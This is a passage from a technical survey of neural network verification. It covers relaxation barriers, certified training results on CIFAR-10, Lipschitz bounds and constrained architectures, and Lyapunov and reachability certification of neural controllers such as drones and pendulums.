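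The alternative method first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to resolve the easy images. For the remaining images, it represents a few important units exactly, using a 0-or-1 variable for each, and approximates the other units with triangles. Across the six difficult networks, this reduced the share of unresolved images from 20–58% to 8–15%, and took an average of 46 to about 420 seconds per image.

### The convex relaxation barrier

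By 2019 there were many fast verifiers that replaced ReLU units with linear inequalities, each a little tighter than the last. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that these methods all fit one framework, in which the verifier relaxes each layer separately. For ReLU units, the tightest relaxation in this framework uses the full triangle for every unit. Some verifiers instead solve a dual problem, which bounds the margin by penalizing violations of each constraint. Salman and colleagues proved that these verifiers have the same limit on tightness.

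They then computed the limit itself, which took more than 22 years of processor time. For each image, they compared the largest ε that the best relaxation could certify with the smallest change that an attack needed to alter the label. The true threshold lies between these two numbers. The attack's number was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large, and the best relaxation was only slightly better than an existing fast method. A weak attack could explain part of the gap, but the best relaxation also did little better than the fast method on a related measure, the share of images that an attacker could get mislabelled. Where exact answers were available for that share, it was not much closer to them.

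The barrier applies only to methods that relax each layer on its own and do not split. In the example above, the triangles allow outputs of a = ¾ and b = 0 at x = ½, although the true outputs there are ½ and 0. Both units take x as input, with shifts that differ by ½, so a never exceeds b + ½. Adding this inequality bounds t = a − 2b by ½ − b, which is at most ½ because b is never negative, so no splitting is needed.

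An inequality that involves several units at once, like this one, is called a multi-neuron relaxation. Computing such inequalities for a whole network takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only a few units, which they choose with the rules that branch and bound uses to decide where to split. They added the method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and tested it on fully connected networks for handwritten digits. With the method, Marabou solved 49% more problems in 17% less time.

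Verifiers can also get past the barrier without joint inequalities. The triangle is the tightest description of a unit in terms of its summed input, but inequalities that use the separate inputs can be tighter. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used such inequalities for single units in a fast verifier, which outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier.

Semidefinite relaxations start from an exact description of a ReLU unit: a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The relaxation replaces each product of variables in the last condition with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix. It then requires the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, as computed from the matrix, to be nonnegative. Real products always satisfy this, so the bound is valid, and the matrix connects units that the triangles treat separately. But the matrix grows with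 the square of the number of units. According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), these relaxations remain too computationally demanding for networks with more than about 10,000 units.

Three papers from 2026 try to reduce that cost or get more out of it:

- Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, add the condition that the entries of the matrix are not negative. In a test on 100 small networks, the bound matched the exact answer 95% of the time. Their faster solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, which does not give a valid bound, so a separate check has to confirm each result.
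- Maleki, Sadig and Sidibomma (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, keep only some of the conditions on products. On one network for handwritten digits, they certified as many images as a semidefinite method in up to 86% less time.
- Chiu and colleagues combine semidefinite bounds with back-substitution for a different specification, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change and not the change to each pixel value. Boxes suit this specification badly, because the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture. On five networks, their method raised the certified share by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

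None of these papers reports a comparable gain for per-pixel changes on large CIFAR-10 networks. The strongest certified results in that setting depend mostly on training the network to be easy to verify.

### Training a network that is easy to certify

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. For a picture with margins mᵢ, the usual loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), which falls as the margins grow. Training for robustness would ideally minimise the largest loss over all permitted changes to the picture, but computing that loss is as hard as verification.

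Adversarial training uses a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It runs an attack that repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the altered picture. Certified training uses an upper bound, which it gets by replacing each margin in the loss with a lower bound on that margin. Suppose there is one rival class, the true worst margin is 0.5, the attack finds a picture with a margin of 0.8, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1. The true worst-case loss is 0.47, but adversarial training uses 0.37 and certified training uses 1.31. Reducing the certified loss to near zero would guarantee a robust network.

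Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse networks in practice, even though these bounds are closer to the loss that matters. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that training with linear relaxations has consistently done worse than training with plain intervals, and they cite two explanations.

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. The rule for choosing slopes shows how this can happen. If a unit's input ranges from −1 to 0.99, the rule gives the lower line a slope of 0, so the line stays at 0. If a tiny change in the parameters extends the range to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the lower line drops to −1 at its lowest point. Interval bounds change smoothly over the same step, so gradient descent can optimise a loss based on them.

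Another reason, according to Mao and colleagues, is that training on intervals produces networks for which interval bounds are tight, while training on other relaxations does not. Interval bounds are loose for the toy network, whose units respond to x in opposite directions, but exact for ReLU(x) + ReLU(x). Training can therefore lower the interval loss by avoiding units that respond in opposite directions, but this restricts the functions the network can compute and reduces its accuracy.

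Both explanations concern training, so the paradox doesn't imply that loose bounds are better in principle. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) cites evidence that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and also cites attempts to make the loss of such networks easier to minimise.

Current methods combine training under attack with training on interval bounds. A typical loss is (1 − w) times the loss under attack plus w times the interval loss, with w between 0 and 1. This mixture is not an upper bound on the worst loss, but it doesn't need to be, since a sound verifier checks the finished network. On a harder image set, Melis and colleagues found that lowering w raised ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

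The newest methods add a teacher, a second network trained only with adversarial training. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal values. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains it to give attacked pictures the class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives percentages of test images. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still labels correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, has been run on them. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change to the image alters the label.

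| ε | Training | Source | Ordinary | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| 2/255 | Intervals only (older) | Melis and colleagues | 67.5 | – | 56.0 |
| 2/255 | SortNet (older) | Melis and colleagues | 67.7 | – | 56.9 |
| 2/255 | Adversarial only (teacher) | De Palma | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
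| 8/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| 8/255 | Intervals only (older) | Melis and colleagues | 48.5 | – | 35.3 |
| 8/255 | SortNet (older) | Melis and colleagues | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial only (teacher) | De Palma | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |

The certified figures for the teachers cover only the first 500 test images, because branch and bound takes so long on these networks. The figures for CC-Dist are averages over six training runs, and the 95% confidence interval for certified accuracy at 8/255 is plus or minus half a point. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is therefore small. When Melis and colleagues trained both methods themselves with the same teacher, the lead at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points, but they acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist might narrow it.

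Mixed training has helped much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. AD-CERT certifies nine points more than training on intervals alone at 2/255, but only about half a point more at 8/255, where its ordinary accuracy is five points higher. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, 40.4%. It is not a ReLU network, and its design limits how fast the output can change, an approach the next section covers. AD-CERT's accuracy under attack is below 40.4%, so even a perfect verifier could not bring its certified accuracy up to SortNet's. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

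### Two different costs

One drawback of certification is that some safe images stay unresolved. Their share is at most the difference between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. For AD-CERT, this difference is 3.3 points at 2/255 and less than one point at 8/255. The verifier therefore failed to certify at most 5% of the robust, correctly labelled images at 2/255, and at most slightly over 2% at 8/255. For the teachers, it failed to certify nearly all the images that might have been robust.

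Certified training also lowers accuracy. CC-Dist's ordinary accuracy is about 7 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 23 points below at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack is also two to five points lower, so the certifiable network is somewhat less robust in practice than the one without certificates. Certified training therefore removes most of the unresolved cases partly by producing a worse classifier. An extreme example is a large network that Liao and colleagues used for comparison at 8/255. The verifier resolved every image in about two seconds, but the network labelled only 29% of them correctly.

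Of 100 typical test images given to the AD-CERT networks at 2/255, about 65 are certified, 3 are unresolved, 11 are labeled correctly until an attack changes the label, and 21 are mislabeled even without an attack. At 8/255, the numbers are 36, 1, 17 and 46. A better verifier could certify at most 3 more images at 2/255 and 1 more at 8/255.

A system can pass an unresolved image to a person, because the verifier reports that it found no proof, but a wrong label on an unaltered picture comes with no such warning. Proofs can also take too long to run on every new picture. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image, which is too long for a camera in a moving car. A user who relies instead on the certified share of a test set has an estimate for similar pictures but no proof for the picture at hand.

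### Changes that pixel distance leaves out

Many ordinary changes to a picture fall outside the certified range, so a certificate does not show whether the label would stay the same after them. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255/255. Rotating it slightly has a similar effect. Brightening every pixel by 9/255 is hard to see, but it exceeds 8/255, the larger of the two limits in the table.

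A separate specification for rotation could cover every picture produced by turning the original by up to three degrees. A verifier that works with boxes would need a range of values for each pixel over those angles. The ranges would be wide near edges, and the box would contain many pictures that are not rotations of the original, so the bound could be very loose. Fog and rain are harder, because someone would first have to define mathematically which pictures count as the same scene in fog or rain.

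Chiu and colleagues see robustness research moving towards semantic changes to an image, expressed as small movements in a network's internal representation of it. They work on Euclidean distance partly because they consider it the natural measure of those movements. A certificate based on that distance would cover fog only if the permitted movements included the effects of fog, and the proof cannot establish that they do.

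A certificate also doesn't establish that the original label is right. AD-CERT mislabels 46% of unaltered pictures at 8/255, and some of those wrong labels may receive valid certificates. Researchers can exclude these mistakes from certified accuracy because they know the correct classes of their test images, but they can't do this for a new picture whose class is unknown.

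## Bounding how fast a network's output can change

The verifiers in the previous section start over for every picture, and some take minutes each time. It takes less computation to bound, once for the whole network, how fast its output can change as the input changes. After that, certifying a picture takes one run of the network and one division.

### From a rate of change to a safe distance

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio of output change to input change, or more exactly the smallest number L for which

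‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for Euclidean length. The toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, has L = 1.

Suppose a classifier's highest score exceeds the next by a margin m. The smallest change that brings the two level lowers one by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, and its Euclidean length is m/√2. If the input moves a distance r, the scores move by at most Lr. The label therefore cannot change as long as

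r < m/(√2 L).

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves this result and uses it to certify classifiers of handwritten digits. With m = 1 and L = 100, the certified distance is 0.007. If the true constant is only 5, the label is safe up to 0.14, twenty times as far. Even the exact constant can give false negatives, because it is the fastest rate of change anywhere, and the scores may change more slowly near a given picture.

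An estimate of L that is too low is worse, because it produces false certificates. Comparing many pairs of inputs gives only a lower bound on L, since the sample may not include the worst pair. If the true constant is 100 and the sampled estimate is 5, the formula gives 0.14 when it should give 0.007. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the power method, which many programs use to compute the constant of a single layer, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early also inflates the certificates.

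A lower bound on L can still show that a network is fragile. In an example from Brau and colleagues, ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture. The margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so L must be at least 10.2/(0.07√2), or about 100. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness without an upper bound on L.

Computing L exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved this even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They showed that a fast method for computing L could also be used to maximise any convex quadratic function over a cube, which is known to be NP-hard. The maximum lies at a corner of the cube, and each corner corresponds to an on-off pattern of the ReLU units.

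An upper bound on L also limits how much a network's performance can worsen when its input distribution shifts. In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) prove that if the inputs shift by an average distance ρ, the average loss rises by at most the product of ρ, L and the rate at which the loss changes with the output. Any valid upper bound on L can be used here, even a loose one. But the result assumes that the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same, and it requires a valid value for ρ.

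### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. If one layer lengthens any change by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 2, they lengthen it by at most a factor of 6. The constant for a linear layer is the spectral norm of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. The constant for a ReLU layer is 1.

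The toy network's first layer turns a change d in x into the pair (d, −d), which is √2 times as long. The second layer adds the two entries, which can lengthen a change by a factor of up to √2. Multiplying these factors gives a bound of 2, but the true constant is 1. The bound is loose because the second layer lengthens a change most when the two entries are equal, and the first layer always produces opposite entries. The ReLU units then remove one of the entries, so for positive x the second layer receives the change (d, 0) and the output changes by d.

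The bound gets looser with depth. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that if each layer stretches one direction far more than the others, and these directions are unrelated from layer to layer, the product is too large by a factor of about π for every layer of units, or roughly 100 for a network with five linear layers. They also trained networks with only two inputs, for which a grid search finds nearly the true constant. For four layers, the product was 33 and the search gave 6.6. For ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the search gave 17.1, a gap that would make every certified distance about 1,100 times too short. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was 36 million, so a margin of 1 would certify a distance of 0.00000002.

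### A tighter bound from semidefinite programming

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, assumes that the slope of every unit stays between two known limits. For a ReLU unit the limits are 0 and 1, so if the unit's input changes by z, its output changes by some amount a between 0 and z. This is equivalent to a(z − a) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a nonnegative weight, adds the results, and searches for the weights that give the smallest bound on L. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that is solvable in polynomial time.

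On the toy network the proof fits on one line. Let x change by d and the outputs of the two units by a and b. The units' inputs change by d and −d, so a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by a + b, and multiplying out confirms that

d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b).

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than d. The bound is 1, which is exact.

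Changing one sign gives the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes x, so its constant is also 1. But the inequalities allow a = d and b = −d together, as if both units were on at once, which would change the output by 2d. LipSDP therefore cannot prove a bound below 2, which is no better than the product of the norms.

On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP tighter than two earlier methods, one of which was Scaman and Virmaux's improvement on the layer product. They also report that their bounds almost coincide with the true constants. In place of the true constants, they used the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower bound on L. For ReLU networks, this norm can exceed L. In the example with the changed sign, it is 2, twice the true constant. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how loose the bounds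 are for ReLU networks.

The running time grows quickly with the number of units. A network with one hidden layer took 5 seconds with 500 units and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network with 50,000 units in about the same time by splitting it into blocks of five layers and multiplying the blocks' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of multiplying bounds for individual layers.

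They had originally also proposed a more accurate variant that adds an inequality for each pair of units, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed with a counterexample that this variant can give false bounds. The added inequalities imply that if the inputs of two units change by the same amount, their outputs do too, which is false when, for instance, one ReLU unit is on and the other is off. The counterexample is a network that approximates a cosine by subtracting one unit's output from another's. The two inputs always change equally, so the faulty inequality implies that the network's output never changes, and the method accepts an arbitrarily small L even though the true constant is about 1. The version with one inequality per unit is unaffected.

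Later work has concentrated on computing these bounds faster. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split LipSDP's large matrix condition into smaller ones without loosening the bound. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, still call the use of LipSDP on very large networks an open question. They derive formulas for bounds that need no semidefinite solver and fall between LipSDP and the layer product in both tightness and computation time.

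### Networks with the bound built in

Engineers can also design the network to have a small bound. Most such designs keep every layer's constant at or below 1, so the whole network's constant is at most 1 and the certified distance is at least m/√2. They usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation (2025)* explains that the product of the layers' constants then becomes a meaningful bound. SortNet, which had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the previous section, applies the same principle to per-pixel distance.

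Brau and colleagues distinguish designs by how they enforce the limit. Some add a penalty during training that makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so it gives no strict guarantee. Others use a formula that turns any set of parameters into an orthogonal matrix, or a training algorithm that moves only between orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take the last approach and train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. They replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts, and replace ReLU units with units that compute absolute values.

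Standard attention layers, the core of the transformers behind language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by weights that also depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

A small constant is useless if the margins are tiny, so training penalises any margin below √2 ε, where ε is the distance to be certified. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results as percentages of CIFAR-10 test images. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, and an image generator produced the extra training images.

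| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Ordinary | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

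A certificate for one of these distances covers fewer changes than a per-pixel limit of the same size. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 values alters each by only 0.65/255. To cover every change of up to 2/255 per value, a Euclidean certificate would have to reach 111/255, slightly beyond the last column.

The table also limits the number of false negatives. The share of images that are both robust and correctly labelled can't exceed the network's ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under attack would give a tighter limit, but Hu and colleagues don't list it. Their best network therefore fails to certify at most 12% of the robust, correctly labelled images at 36/255, and at most 40% at 108/255. The actual shares could be much lower.

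Results are weaker on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest LipNeXt model labels 57.0% of the images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a distance of 36/255. Its certified share is half a point higher than that of a BRONet with 86 million parameters that had extra training images. A second LipNeXt model, trained for a distance of 1, labels 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%, against 14.2% for an earlier design. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 with about 26 million parameters and no constraint on how fast its output can change, labels about 76% correctly.

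### Whether the constraint itself limits accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much of this loss comes from the limit on L. Pauli and colleagues state that a network generally fits its data worse as the limit tightens. Hu and colleagues describe the usual criticism that Lipschitz networks underfit even small image sets and soon stop improving as they get larger. If both layers of the toy network must have norms of at most 1, it can compute ½|x| but not |x|, so the product bound halves the slope.

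Limiting the Lipschitz constant L does not by itself rule out any labelling that a network with a finite constant can produce. Dividing all of the network's scores by L gives a network whose constant is 1 and does not change which class scores highest. Accuracy stays the same, and so do the certified distances, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the constant. If limiting L lowers accuracy, the cause must be layers that cannot represent the rescaled function or training that fails to find it.

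Better layers can remove some of that obstacle. A residual layer, which adds its input back to its output, can instead compute |x| as x + 2·ReLU(−x) while keeping a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks of this kind can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on a bounded region. It is unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

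Experiments also suggest that a high constant is often unnecessary. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants (2025)* compares two small CIFAR-10 networks that are both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Because their accuracy is so low, the comparison is weak evidence about the best classifiers. Hu and colleagues offer stronger evidence from a 400-class part of ImageNet, where making LipNeXt four times as wide raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Earlier designs may therefore have stopped improving for reasons other than the constraint. But doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers gained almost nothing. More data also helps, though Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy.

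The two large ImageNet models both have a constant of at most 1, but the one trained to be robust over the longer distance is 16 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. The limit on L can't explain that difference, so it must come from how they were trained, most plausibly from the larger margins. The model trained for the shorter distance is still about 19 points less accurate than ResNet-50, and none of these experiments shows how much of that gap better layers or more data could close.

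## Neural controllers that must stay in a safe region

A controller repeatedly measures the state of a machine, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action, such as the thrust of each rotor. Each action affects the next state, so a series of individually reasonable actions can end in an accident, as in the ACAS Xu encounters that led to collisions. A neural controller should therefore be judged by the set of all starting states from which the controlled system stays safe.

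Often the system should also settle at a target, such as a steady hover. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it does so. Computing this region exactly would mean following infinitely many trajectories for an unlimited time, which is rarely possible, so engineers certify a smaller set inside it. States in the region but outside the certified set are false negatives.

### Functions that fall along every trajectory

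A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that behaves like energy. Let the controlled system follow dx/dt = f(x), with the target at x = 0. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, state the classical theorem. A set S around the target lies inside the region of attraction if

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in S;
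- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 everywhere in S except at the target;
- no trajectory that starts in S leaves it.

The expression ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, so one can check the second condition without solving the equations of motion.

The usual way to meet the third condition is to let S be a level set, the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c, and to choose c small enough that the first two conditions hold throughout it. A trajectory that starts in S cannot leave, because V starts at or below c and keeps falling. The trajectory also approaches the target. For any positive δ below c, V falls at no less than some fixed rate while it is between δ and c, so it eventually drops below δ. Every state in the level set therefore belongs to the region of attraction, which makes the level set a sound inner estimate of that region.

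Even if V falls at a given state, the trajectory from there may later reach a state where V rises. The largest level set that works can therefore leave out many states where V falls.

A barrier function proves only that the system never enters an unsafe state. Its level set must contain all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the function must fall along trajectories at the edge of the set. The system may move in any way inside the set, so a pendulum that swings forever within its permitted angles can have a barrier certificate although it never settles. Li and colleagues use the same idea when they cannot obtain a full Lyapunov proof, showing that V falls throughout a thin band around a level set, so no trajectory can cross the band outwards.

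### One unknown coefficient

Consider a system with a single state variable,

dx/dt = −x + kx³,

where k is constant but known only to lie between 0.5 and 2. The first term pulls x towards zero, while the second pushes it away and wins when x is large. With V = x²,

dV/dt = 2x(−x + kx³) = −2x²(1 − kx²).

dV/dt is negative when |x| < 1/√k. Since k could be as high as 2, the proof has to use the upper bound dV/dt ≤ −2x²(1 − 2x²), which is negative for |x| < 0.71, so the certified region is |x| < 0.71.

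If k is really 0.5, the true region is |x| < 1.41, and the certificate covers only half of it. A system that starts at x = 1 would settle, but it cannot be certified because x would grow without limit from the same start if k were 2. If more precise measurements showed that k is at most 0.8, the certified region would grow to |x| < 1.12. A better choice of V would not enlarge it, because it is already the largest region that meets the specification for every k from 0.5 to 2.

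Such losses compound as the number of state variables grows. A region half as wide in each of six directions as the true one has 1/64 of the true one's volume.

When the equations are fully known, a stricter function can recover the exact region. Zubov's theorem requires a function W that rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the edge of the true region and satisfies ∇W·f = −Ψ(1 − W) for some positive function Ψ. In the example, W = kx² satisfies these conditions with Ψ = 2kx², and W < 1 gives exactly |x| < 1/√k. Most systems have no such formula, so Li and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately and then verify the weaker Lyapunov conditions.

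### Training a controller together with its certificate

Researchers usually train the controller and V together, since a controller trained alone may have no simple Lyapunov function. They often search for states that violate the conditions, train both on those states, and repeat until the search finds no more. A verifier then tries to prove that no such states exist. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses branch and bound for this step. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) uses ReLU networks and an exact solver on systems with two to four state variables.

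Removing the violations does not make the verifier's bounds tight, so the final proof can take hours. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on the bounds themselves. They treat time as a series of steps, and their condition applies to every state in a chosen box where V is below a threshold. In one step, V must shrink by at least a fixed fraction and the state must not jump out of the box. The method, CT-BaB, works as follows:

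1. Divide the box into tens of thousands of smaller boxes.
2. For each small box, use linear relaxation to compute an upper bound on how badly any state in it violates the condition. Train the controller and V to bring these bounds down to zero.
3. After each pass, halve every box whose bound is still positive, in the direction that lowers the training loss most.
4. Throughout, penalise the networks if too few randomly chosen states have V below the threshold. Without this penalty, training could succeed by shrinking the region to almost nothing.
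5. Give the final boxes to the verifier α,β-CROWN, which splits them further until it has proved the condition on all of them.

The table compares the results with those of the 2024 method that searches for violations. Volumes combine different units, such as metres and radians, so they are comparable only within a row. Times include training and verification.

| System | State variables | Certified volume, 2024 method | Certified volume, CT-BaB | CT-BaB's share of the box | Time, 2024 method | Time, CT-BaB |
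|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 239 | 505 | 88% | 8.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% | 13.1 min | 3.4 min |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 52% | 8.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 3.3 | 54.4 | 1.0% | 1.2 h | 1.5 h |
| Drone with lidar only | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 9.0 h | 2.8 h |

In the last row, the controller has to infer the drone's height, tilt and speeds from four lidar distances. The eight state variables are the four true quantities and the errors in the controller's estimates of them. Training ended with 20 million boxes, 94% of which already had a proof. The verifier took 0.8 hours to settle the rest, examining another 2.7 billion boxes. When it started from the undivided box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

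The certified volume for this drone is 164 times that of the 2024 method, which in eight dimensions means a region about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The comparison doesn't measure how loose either proof is, because each method trains its own controller, and a larger certified region may reflect a better controller, a tighter proof or both. Measuring the false negatives would require the true region of each controller, which is unknown.

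The box can also exclude safe states. Li and colleagues let it grow during training, and for the pendulum they certified an area of about 2,950, five times the area of Shi and colleagues' entire box. Their version treats time as continuous, which makes the proofs harder. Verifying a cart that balances a pole, with four state variables, took 21 hours. For a drone with six, it took 58 hours to prove only that the system never leaves one level set. They checked that the drone settles by searching for violations, without a proof.

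For a drone with 12 state variables, long searches kept finding states where V did not fall, so V is not a valid certificate. The controller may still work, since more than a million simulated flights from random starting states all settled at the target. By the rule for trials without a failure, this supports a failure rate below about three in a million for starts drawn the same way. Faster verifiers may allow full proofs for more systems. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team claims that a new technique cuts the running time for verifying Lyapunov functions by more than half.

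Shi and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known exactly, including the drone's mass of 0.486 kilograms, so the certificate does not cover a drone with a different payload. One could let the mass vary over a range, as k did in the example, but the certified region would generally shrink.

### Following a whole set of states forward

Reachability analysis starts with the set of permitted initial states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in next. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analysed. If one does, the analysis does not settle whether the system is safe, because the set may also contain states that the system can never reach.

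Each step starts from the enlarged set from the previous step, so the errors accumulate. Suppose the state changes from x to x + u at each step and the controller sets u = −x/2, which halves the state. A verifier that bounds x and u separately starts with x in [−1, 1], computes u in [−0.5, 0.5], and puts the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001, but the computed range is about ±58. This is the dependency problem from the toy network, repeated at every step. Practical tools reduce it with the same remedies, carrying formulas and splitting the starting set.

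Developers of such tools compare them every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the results of four tools in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, on 12 benchmarks whose neural controllers have at most a thousand units each. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) judged the results of all four tools repeatable in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*.

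One of the tools, immrax, changes the problem by letting the controller act continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The other three work on the original versions, which comprise 23 cases. Together they proved 14 safe, refuted seven and left two unresolved. If both unresolved cases are safe, the three tools together failed to certify two of 16 safe cases, but individual tools missed more. The table lists the cases that at least one tool could not settle, and one easier case for comparison. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

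| Case | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone climbs to a set height and stays there | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unresolved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unresolved | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unresolved |
| Same task, training on sets of states | 4 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
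| Cart balances a pole | 4 | unresolved | unresolved | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unresolved | – | unresolved |

Two tools proved the drone safe, so JuliaReach's failure to prove it is a definite false negative. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting set to 1% of its width in each of six directions, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. CROWN-Reach proved safety for the original starting set by dividing it into 1,024 boxes.

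The cart's controller acts 50 times a second and the specification runs for ten seconds, so a verifier has to cover 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency makes the bounds loose. CORA found a proof when each starting range was cut to 40% of its width, which left 2.6% of the original volume of starting states. In the docking case, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Simulations look safe, but the set CORA computes grows too large to prove safety. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the range of each starting velocity.

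How a controller was trained made a large difference, as it did for image classifiers. For the robot, CORA verified the controller trained on whole sets of states about 180 times as fast as the ordinary one. The tools have improved more slowly. Some became faster, but they prove, refute and leave unresolved essentially the same cases as in 2025.

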